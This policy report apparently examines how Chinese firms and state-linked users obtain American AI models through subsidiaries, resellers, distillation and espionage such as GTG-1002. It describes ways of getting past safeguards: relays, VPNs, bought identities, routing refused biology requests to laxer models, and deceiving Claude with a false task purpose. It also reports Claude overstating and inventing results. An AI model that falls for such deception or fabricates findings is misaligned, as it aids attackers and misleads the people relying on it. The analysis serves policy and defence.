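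OpenAI decides whether to sell to a customer based on location and whether it can supervise the customer, while Google decides largely based on location. Google told the *Financial Times* that its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and conceded that sophisticated users can get around geographical restrictions. Because Hong Kong is Chinese territory, Google's policy is harder to defend as a security measure than as a description of where it does business.

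Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their policies since July, but the changes have not made the policies more alike. Anthropic's new wording took effect on 12 November 2026. It applies where people or organisations in an unsupported region hold a majority stake or control, and Anthropic called it a clarification, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Since 20 November, OpenAI has required its approval for services that give others direct access to its models. A Chinese cloud company would therefore need approval to offer GPT models to its own customers, but a shopping app would not need it merely because it has a GPT model built in.

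OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also spells out the company's ban on using its models to train competing ones. A customer may not use OpenAI's models to write a competing model's training tasks, score its attempts or select its training data. The ban also covers answers that a customer collected for another purpose and later supplied for training. If a Singapore subsidiary bought access for customer service and saved the exchanges, it would break the rule by sending them to the Qwen team a year later. National security and intelligence uses also need OpenAI's approval. But the policy does not restrict customers by ownership, so it does not exclude a Singapore subsidiary for having a Chinese parent.

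### Watching a customer or refusing it

OpenAI can cite one case in which supervision led to action. In June 2026 it suspended Alibaba-affiliated API users over suspected distillation and reported the activity to the American government. A company that sells openly knows whom to suspend and can compare an account's traffic with the customer's stated purpose.

It is hard to judge how well this worked. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* records that OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the *Financial Times* contacted it in July. The reports don't give the number of accounts or exchanges, or say when the suspicious activity began. Stopping a collector after a thousand exchanges would be a success for monitoring, but after ten million the collector might already have most of the useful answers.

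Distillation is also the easiest kind of misuse for monitoring to catch, because someone collecting a model's outputs tends to send many similar prompts that systematically cover a skill. Most other transfers leave no such pattern in the requests. Suppose an engineer at a Singapore subsidiary asks for a program that spreads work evenly across 5,000 servers. Her request would look the same whether the servers handled Malaysian shopping orders or a Chinese police force's video archive. The provider can see the request and the code it returns, but it cannot see the company repository where the code is then stored, which colleagues in China may also be able to access.

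Chinese law bars technology companies from moving private data out of the country, according to The Irish Times, so a parent company could not lawfully send a Chinese hospital's patient records to its Singapore unit for an American model to analyse. The law does little to prevent distillation, which needs no private records, or to stop the unit from sending finished code back to China.

Defenders of open sales can reply that refusing to sell to Chinese companies does not keep them out. The *Financial Times* found several using Claude despite Anthropic's ban, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks that disguised their location. Other companies gained access through foreign subsidiaries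 and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic responded by looking for signs such as the time zone set on a user's computer, and by pursuing the relay services that pass requests through overseas accounts. A provider that sells openly has less need to look for such workarounds, at least among customers who buy from it directly.

The ban on Claude still makes access worse for people who get around it. An engineer with a personal subscription can lose it at any time, so her employer would be unwise to build a product on it. A corporate contract gives the employer an agreed price, technical support and enough capacity for thousands of staff. The ban therefore probably reduces how much Chinese companies get from Claude, though they clearly still get something.

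The argument for watching known customers also assumes that they use the accounts the provider is watching. A company can send its ordinary work through a lawful account and anything it wants to hide through others. Alibaba's case suggests that neither selling to a determined buyer nor refusing to sell guarantees much. OpenAI allowed some Alibaba affiliates in and came to suspect distillation, while Anthropic kept the company out and later accused it of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, an accusation on which Alibaba has not commented. Selling to such a company adds an account the provider can monitor but does not close the hidden ones. The argument is much stronger for a Chinese-owned hotel chain or shipping line, which has no model to train and little reason to run hidden accounts.

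Revenue is a weaker argument for these sales than it first appears. Money from Alibaba helps pay for the next American model, and a customer that can't buy from OpenAI may spend the same money on a Chinese model. But if the model's answers also help train Qwen, OpenAI is selling training material to a competitor at its ordinary usage price. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who opposes such sales, complains that the White House talks of beating China at AI without using export controls, which he considers the most effective way to do it.

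### What would prove a transfer

The sellers' records could show that a subsidiary was sharing its access with its parent. Logins from Hangzhou on a Singapore account would be good evidence, as would prompts containing code from a product that only the parent sells. An internal contract under which the subsidiary supplied model answers to the parent would be stronger evidence. To establish distillation, investigators would want the training data, because a student model can resemble its teacher for other reasons.

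A PLA contract notice naming Alibaba's cloud business would show that Alibaba sells to the military, but Alibaba could fill the order with its own model, Qwen. To prove that American capability reached the military, investigators would have to show that the delivered system sent requests to an American model, that Alibaba's staff used one to build the system, or that a request to one contained military material. A careful engineer would remove anything recognisable before sending such a request.

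The July reports on the Singapore sales offered no evidence of either kind. They established that the subsidiaries had access, and critics inferred the rest from the subsidiaries' ownership and the parent companies' place on the 1260H list. That inference is reasonable as a statement of risk, but it doesn't show whether the PLA received any useful code.

The closest published example involves a different seller. Ant, the Chinese payments company in which Alibaba holds a large minority stake, reportedly gave employees corporate Claude accounts tied to its Singapore entity. If the report is right, a Chinese group used a foreign subsidiary to give access to staff outside that subsidiary, which is what critics fear from the OpenAI and Google sales. However, the report concerns employees of a payments company, not military personnel.

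OpenAI's suspension of the Alibaba-affiliated users might be a second example. If those users were collecting answers for the Qwen team, they were transferring capability from a permitted account to the parent company's own models. However, OpenAI has described only a suspicion, and the reports do not establish that the users worked for the Singapore subsidiary. OpenAI passed its findings to the American government, so officials may already know whether this was such a case.

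## The resale of American model access inside China

An engineer in mainland China whose employer has no Singapore subsidiary can still buy access to Claude or GPT from a reseller. The reseller, which Chinese developers call a transfer station, forwards the engineer's requests through accounts it holds abroad and sends back the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid this. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and keep using their normal programming tools. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers advertising openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram.

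### Prices, sellers and customers

In a May 2026 study of this market, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that resellers usually charge one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar. One yuan is about 14 cents, so the discount is about 86%. She puts discounts generally at 70% to 90%. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* cites a single contributor to the forum Hacker News who claimed a discount of 93%.

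Part of the discount comes from Anthropic's flat-rate subscriptions. Its Max plan costs $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more out of it than $200 would buy at the API's price per token. A reseller can split one subscription among many customers. If it charges one yuan per dollar's worth of tokens, it recovers the $200 once they have used about $1,400 worth in total, and the rest is profit. Resellers also sell other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts meant for universities and companies. Some use accounts that cost them almost nothing because they were bought with stolen payment cards, though Qian could not verify how common this is.

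She doubts that these savings explain the lowest prices, at 10% of the official rate or less. Several Chinese developers say that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the customers' saved conversations, which are valuable as training data.

Some businesses in this trade supply accounts, some run the servers, and some buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals on Taobao. Almost none do all three. When Anthropic bans one operator, its suppliers and customers remain, so a replacement can open within hours.

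Estimates of the market's size are rough. In October 2026 The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported that, by one occupant's count, six of about 30 tenants in an office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, sold access to Claude and other models. Ahn (안, 2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a Korean column based partly on the same reporting, puts the national total at thousands to tens of thousands of sellers. A later retelling, DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, gives only "tens of thousands". Even an exact count of sellers would not show how much American capability they pass on, because one seller may have a dozen customers and another thousands.

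Qian's buyers include professors, students, hobbyists, programmers at technology companies, and businesses that build the models into their own products. Many want help with code. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for programming. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), American models held the top six places in a ranking of coding ability that June. Price matters too, because Chinese laboratories and universities are short of money and a reseller may charge a tenth of what an American customer pays.

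The trade is also irregular under Chinese law. Qian noted in *How to Use Banned US Models in China* (2025) that Beijing had explicitly banned only ChatGPT. But anyone who offers an AI service in China must register it and pass a security assessment, which most resellers skip. Small resellers usually escape punishment, but the risk grows with size, which probably helps keep the market divided among many small sellers.

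### What resale does to measurement

Anthropic sees the reseller's account and overseas server, not the user. This distorts even simple statistics, such as use by country. Qian suspects that Chinese users help explain why Singapore led the world in Claude use per head in April 2026. She writes that she uses Claude from mainland China through Singapore.

A reseller's traffic also mixes unrelated customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller account through which more than a dozen such customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour having Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application for a state-associated laboratory. The proposed work involved live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus.

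A Chinese studio that ran dating apps also bought its access to Claude through resellers. It had Claude pose as real people, and its fake profiles accounted for about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Someone looking for the heaviest users of resold access would find the studio long before the virologist, whose request volume would not have stood out.

Buyers can't be sure which model they are using. A reseller can sell access to Anthropic's Opus but secretly send requests to a cheaper Anthropic model or a Chinese one. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 of these services and found widespread substitution. On a medical test, a model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while the official version scored 84%.

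In the earlier example, a shipbuilder's staff fix 40 faults a week with a local model and 100 with a frontier model. If the shipbuilder bought access from a reseller that sent half the staff's requests to a model no better than the local one, they would fix about 70, and the uplift would fall from 60 to 30. If the reseller sent nearly every request to a model worse than the local one, the uplift would be negative. A survey would still count all the staff as Claude users, while Anthropic's records would show only the requests that reached Claude.

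Besides substitution, resellers can cheat customers by overbilling them. A reseller that charges a seventh of the official price per token but bills for twice as many tokens is offering 71% off, not 86%. Some overbilling may be deliberate, but some is a side effect of moving customers between accounts, because the model then has to process the earlier parts of a long job again at full price.

Resale may also give the lasting gain to someone other than the buyer. The shipbuilder's staff might keep only a few scripts after the reseller closes. But if the reseller saved their exchanges with the model and sold them to an AI developer, the developer could train on them for years. In May, Qian called such sales unverified. In September, Anthropic accused the Chinese company SenseTime of training on transcripts bought from data vendors.

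### How much of the trade serves state-linked buyers

The published evidence consists of individual cases, so it does not support an estimate of the state-linked share. Anthropic has published the nearest thing to a count. It searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped with weapons. Anthropic did not name the countries or say how many of the 35 projects came through resellers.

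Anthropic found stronger evidence of demand on a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Many were virologists with links to civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not sell access. The investigation began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic concluded that reseller platforms treat such researchers as important customers. The case shows that some state-linked scientists buy covert access, but Anthropic did not name the countries, so it is unclear whether any of these scientists are Chinese.

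In the clearest Chinese cases, the users had not bought American access and thought they were using Chinese models. A person whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the PLA asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance data on one individual, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded the request to Claude, and DeepSeek did the same with requests from engineers building a case management system for a city police bureau. These users may have benefited from Claude's answers, but their requests are not evidence of demand for American models. The cases also show that some security work goes to commercial services, even though secrecy would suggest keeping it on closed networks.

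Beijing is better placed than Washington to learn who the resellers' customers are. It can demand their payment records from WeChat and Alipay.

### The Ministry of State Security's warning

On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned the public about what it calls AI relay stations. *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026), the warning as carried by Xinhua, says that some stations keep users' data and sell it to model developers for training. It says that some pass off weak models as strong ones, and some hide software that steals passwords or takes control of a customer's computer. It adds that others send data abroad without the required security assessment, which could expose personal information, trade secrets and state secrets.

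The ministry named no companies and gave no cases or figures, so the warning does not establish that any secret has leaked this way. It acknowledged that relay stations fill a gap in the market, and advised users to choose authorised ones and remove sensitive details before sending anything, but did not tell them to stop using the stations. Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks* connects the warning to a four-month campaign against misconduct in AI services, which China's internet regulator announced on 30 April. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interprets the warning as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from AI developers to the services that connect users to them.

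The warning highlights a risk for China, since every request sends information out of the country. While using Kimi, an engineer working on a system for a large state-owned company revealed internal code and valid passwords from several major Chinese companies, which Moonshot passed to Claude. Anthropic says that scientists who use its models inadvertently disclose secrets with defensive value, and that AI providers see activity that governments do not. The capability a state-linked buyer gains from an American model therefore has to be weighed against what the provider, and perhaps the American government, learns from the buyer's requests.

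Resale reduces that intelligence value without removing it. The provider has to work out who is using the model from the content of the requests alone, if it looks at all. An American intelligence agency would learn far more from a PLA engineer with an openly registered account than from the same engineer hidden among a reseller's customers.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, returned to the subject in September. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* quotes him as writing that some Chinese users' careless use of foreign AI products had caused large-scale data leaks. The same month, the internet regulator questioned the seven Chinese companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation and then narrowed its inquiry to DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's reporting as relayed by Ahn. Officials had until then largely tolerated Chinese AI companies' use of American models,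 and Ahn infers that they changed their minds because police and camera data was leaving the country. His inference fits the choice of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two companies that Anthropic accused of secretly using Claude to answer their own customers. Ahn discloses that he is the Korean business partner of MiniMax, another of the seven.

### Identity checks, sanctions and prosecutions

Since April 2026 Anthropic has asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve. It bans accounts that fail the check. But the check identifies the account holder, and in a resale business someone else uses the account. Qian reports that agents recruit people in lower-income countries to pass such checks for account sellers. As a precedent, she cites brokers who collected iris scans for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin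 from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

That price suggests that identity checks do little unless the provider also finds resold accounts quickly. If a verified identity costs a reseller $30 and the account yields $2,000 worth of tokens, the check adds 1.5 cents to the cost of each dollar's worth, which sells for 14 cents. If the provider closes the account after $60 worth, the check adds 50 cents, and the reseller loses money.

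Identity checks also reduce privacy. Honest customers must hand over their documents, and criminals can reuse the recruits' faces to open fraudulent bank accounts. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers but doesn't protect the recruits. For advanced biology, Anthropic wants providers to verify users' institutions and keep some records of users' activity. The virology platform had used a service that stores no requests. Companies with confidential research may also have good reasons to want such a service.

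Dagher, Xiao and Feldman call the resellers' business illegal and argue that American officials can already pursue them by putting companies on the Entity List, imposing financial sanctions or bringing criminal charges. A separate Lawfare article, about Chinese open-weight models, argues that all three measures target supply and cannot change the incentives behind demand. This objection also applies to resale, because a programmer who wants Claude at a seventh of the price will look for another seller. As with the Singapore sales, the Entity List also may not cover hosted access at all.

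Prosecutors would struggle to reach a seller in Haidian. They would have a better chance against the shell companies that, according to DT Next, resellers have set up in the United States, Southeast Asia and the Middle East to sign contracts with Anthropic or AWS. Where resellers use stolen payment cards, prosecutors could also bring fraud charges, which do not depend on how export law treats an API. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory in September 2026 identifying transfer stations as a channel for Chinese AI companies. The advisory can help providers spot resellers but carries no penalty.

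Anthropic's action against the virology platform shows how quickly a reseller can recover. In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and told governments and other AI companies what it had found. The operator was back within days. It then changed its software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. If those models are weaker, Claude's safeguards still reduced how much AI helped the scientists, but Anthropic can no longer see those questions.

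## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude to break into organisations in several countries. It labelled them GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group") and disclosed the campaign on 13 November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. With most resold access, outsiders don't know who used the model or what they got from it, but here Anthropic could see a state-linked user at work and described some of the results.

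### What Anthropic reported

The group used Claude Code, an Anthropic product in which the model writes and runs code for the user. The group built its own software around Claude Code to keep the model working through long jobs, and gave the model a false purpose for the work. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins.

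People chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps, such as starting an attack or deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates from the number, speed and pattern of requests that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic says that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. In one example from the full report, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

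The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented public information as secret. The hackers had to check its results before acting on them.

The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's staff traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran before it was detected.

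### More labour, but little sign of new skill

The 80–90% figure describes how people and the model divided the work. It does not measure uplift, but it allows a rough estimate of the labour saved. If the model did 80% of the work people would otherwise have done, the same staff could handle five times as many targets. At 90%, they could handle ten times as many. These estimates are generous, because the model may have done work that a person would have skipped.

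False results reduce the time saved. Someone who spends ten minutes on each four-hour job could in theory supervise 24 jobs at once. If checking for invented passwords and similar errors takes another 50 minutes per job, the number falls to four. Anthropic did not say how long the checking took.

There is much less evidence that the group gained new skills. It relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and wrote its own code mainly to connect them to Claude. Claude wrote attack code, but Anthropic described nothing that an experienced hacker could not have done. A state hacking service already employs such people, so Claude probably gave it many more hours of competent work and let it pursue many targets at once, which is still a real gain for a service with more targets than staff.

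The success rate does not show how much Claude helped the group. SC Media put the rate at roughly 10–17%, or three to five of the 30 targets, and noted that this could reflect either good defences or the limits of the AI. Suppose the group broke into four organisations. If the same people could have broken into only two with an open-weight model, Claude added two break-ins. If they could have broken into all four but would have needed three more months, Claude saved them three months.

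### The open-weight alternative in September 2025

The group could have downloaded a DeepSeek or Qwen model instead. Most of its other software did not depend on Anthropic. The security tools were free, and the code linking them to Claude used an open standard that other models can also use.

If the group had used an open model, its main handicap would have been the model's weaker abilities. Anthropic says the campaign depended on abilities that models had lacked, or had in a much more basic form, a year earlier. Open models were then six to ten months behind on the British AI Security Institute's hacking tests, so they would have been much closer to that earlier level. The campaign might have been more like the hacking Anthropic had reported that summer, in which people directed the model much more closely. The group could probably still have automated scanning networks and sorting stolen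 files, but it would have needed more people per target and had more errors to check. Anthropic did not test this, so it is an educated guess.

The group's choice of Claude offers a little evidence about the size of the gap between American and Chinese models. Using Claude exposed the hackers' targets and some of their stolen data to an American company. They may have accepted that risk because Claude was much better, but they may also have lacked chips or not expected to be caught. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so it can't rule out that they were running other models at the same time.

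### The missing technical evidence

Investigators who report a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as the attacker's server addresses that let other organisations check their own networks. Anthropic published none, and *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* lists them first among the details missing from the company's account.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that outsiders could do little to check Anthropic's claims, according to CyberScoop. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff", though he also called AI "a super boost", BleepingComputer reported. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who objected that Anthropic had shown off its model's usefulness to intruders while giving defenders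 nothing they could use. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it traced the group to the Chinese state and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the link. It added that this did not necessarily make the attribution wrong.

BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer. Anthropic corrected one error in its summary the day after publication. It had given the rate as thousands of requests per second, when the attack actually made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, so the summary overstated the speed roughly a thousandfold.

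MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, has an entry for the campaign. The entry gives the same outline as Anthropic's account but describes the group more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus".

The criticism most weakens the attribution and the 80–90% figure, since both rest on records that only Anthropic holds. It is less damaging to the basic claim that someone used Claude Code in real break-ins. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, but it also admitted that its safeguards had failed and that some of the model's output was fabricated. On novelty, Beaumont and Anthropic disagree mainly about how much it matters that a model can now operate ordinary tools for hours with little help. They barely disagree about the facts, since Anthropic also reported that the group's tools were ordinary.

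Anthropic has since published indicators for several other hacking operations, including a Russian campaign against Ukrainian and European governments. Defenders can check their networks for signs of those operations, but not for signs of GTG-1002.

### What Chinese state-linked accounts do most

The companies' 2026 reports describe more office work, such as planning and editing, than hacking. In February, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). One user had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the user also asked it to edit status reports on covert influence operations.

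The reports also describe propaganda and software to support it. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) covers accounts, probably from China, that produced comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy. These accounts also sought help designing systems to monitor social media. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that asked for code to automate logins and manage activity across several platforms.

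In a September 2026 report, Anthropic said it had found similar work inside China's security agencies. One operator used Claude in place of a team of analysts to compile files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures. A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then turned the procedure into a manual for its staff. Another user, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to write to potential informants in Syrian dialect and translate their replies. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that this user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

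Some of the work was military. A researcher with apparent links to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build about 16 software modules for planning attacks on radars and air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, apparently intended for the Chinese navy.

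Google's examples are closer to GTG-1002. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used Gemini to look for flaws in devices such as routers. Another group used it to speed up work on software that probably manages a network for hiding the origin of attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, a third group, TEMP.Hex, used Gemini and other AI tools to gather information about people in Pakistan, and soon afterwards included similar targets in a campaign. Google did not see the research lead directly to an attack.

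### What the companies say about novelty

All three companies say more about AI speeding up hostile users' work than about it giving them new abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that these users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain novel offensive capability. Google found that they mostly use AI for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary customers do, and that AI had produced no breakthrough in influence operations. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, but that cheap labour had changed the economics of attacks.

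However, some users may lack the skill to use even an old technique. Anthropic's September report describes a hacking group in Changsha, which it calls GTG-10007, that included two undergraduates. The group had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several in its own laboratory. Experts have long found flaws this way, but two students probably could not have found so many so quickly without AI, so Claude may have given them skill as well as labour.

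The group's connection to the Chinese state is less clear than GTG-1002's. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the group collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, but does not name a sponsor. It also says the group confined its hands-on hacking to victims in China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation.

Anthropic measures uplift by comparing the harm done with AI to the harm done without it. This gives a larger number than a comparison with the best alternative. If the Changsha group could have found ten flaws in a month with Claude, seven with an open-weight model and one unaided, Anthropic's method would give an uplift of nine, but Claude would have added three over the open-weight model.

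### The users who escape notice

These reports cannot show how common such use is, because companies report only what they detect. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious hacking, so it leaves out any account that Anthropic never caught. The September report is even more selective. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for it, and says they are not typical.

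Heavy users are easier to detect. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests until it set off an alarm, but an officer who asks ten careful questions a week about radar design would be much harder to spot. The reports therefore probably overstate the share of state-linked users who run large automated operations and miss many who work quietly. The companies' statements about novelty have the same weakness, because a hacker who needed only one good idea from the model might get it in a single exchange that looked harmless.

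Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. The researcher with apparent links to the Academy of Military Sciences used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network. Neither provider could tell from its own records how much worse its user would have done without its model.

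### What the hackers kept

After Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts, the group had to hand the jobs Claude had been doing for hours at a time to people or a weaker model, unless it found another way to access Claude. Anthropic did not say whether the group returned. Losing an account does not necessarily stop a determined hacker for long. A French-speaking activist described in the September report ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys.

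The group kept whatever data it had already copied. It may also have kept access to some of the networks, because Anthropic found signs that the group had passed this access to other teams for longer operations. Victims who received a warning could shut the intruders out.

The software and experience could help with future attacks. The group had working software for directing an AI model through a break-in, and the records Claude wrote during the attacks. But the software needs a capable model to direct, and the group did not have Claude's weights. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download public frameworks that did much the same thing as the group's software.

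From June 2026 the group could download GLM-5.2. On the British institute's simulated networks, that model matched a Claude model newer than any the group could have used in September 2025. If those tests are a fair guide, the bans denied the group a model of that quality for at most about nine months.

Users who build software with a hosted model can keep more after losing access than users who have the model do the work each time. The bureau that relied on Claude for daily briefings needs another model to write them, though it still has the manual. The electronic-warfare researcher still has the planning software and had already connected it to the model on the internal network. Anthropic describes an even clearer case from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant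 stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the finished system. The flaws the Changsha group found will also stay useful until the makers of the affected products fix them.

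## The distillation campaigns against Claude and ChatGPT

A developer that has trained a student model on Claude's answers keeps that model even if Anthropic closes the developer's accounts, as it did with GTG-1002's. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba often do, a police bureau or an army unit can benefit from Claude without sending it a request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say that Chinese developers have collected answers to train models this way. The companies have published some counts and described some of their evidence, but have not released the underlying records.

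### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 after a training run that reportedly cost about $6 million. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says that as early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API.

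In a memo that TechInformed dates to 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. If OpenAI has that code, it is better evidence than heavy traffic, which can have innocent causes.

### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

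Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three developers of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with the exchanges split very unevenly among the three developers.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, about four fifths of the total. It sought Claude's skill at agentic coding, in which the model works through a long programming job by itself, and at using and coordinating software tools. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million. Its requests covered coding, data analysis, tool use, interpreting images and operating a computer through its screen, and it later tried to obtain Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000. It sought reasoning on many kinds of task and had Claude grade answers against marking schemes. It also asked for politically safe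 versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects.

Anthropic attributed the three campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own systems. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests also fitted the company's published product plans.

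Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to better models, so the switch alone is weak evidence of MiniMax's purpose. It does suggest that MiniMax valued the new model's answers more than further answers from the old one.

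### Alibaba and the later campaigns

In a June 2026 letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. It counted 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the dates as 22 April to 5 June, which works out to about 640,000 a day.

In September, Anthropic described campaigns by seven developers and gave counts for five of them. The counts cover periods of such different lengths that daily averages, calculated here from Anthropic's totals, are easier to compare.

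| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The June letter covers some of the same weeks as the September report, so their counts for Alibaba cannot be added. Alibaba's daily average is more than twice as high in the report as in the letter. Either Alibaba collected faster after 5 June or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it.

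Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Some of these developers also used Claude to build their training systems. Alibaba had it work on internal infrastructure and research into model design. SenseTime had it write the software for its distillation, then start and monitor training runs. Such requests could have shown Anthropic how the answers were being used. This engineering help is a separate benefit of hosted access, because a developer would gain from it even without training on Claude's answers.

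Anthropic gave no counts for SenseTime or MiniMax. It says MiniMax secretly owns a resale service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that MiniMax set it up to collect exchanges. That is a reasonable guess, but a reseller can also make money from the sales.

### Four kinds of training data

Ordinary text-based distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's worked answers. Developers want the teacher's reasoning because the final answer to a hard problem alone shows the student very little about how to solve the next one. Anthropic's models normally return at most a summary of their reasoning, so Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu tried to get the full reasoning.

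Distillation does not require many worked answers. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a Qwen model. The paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

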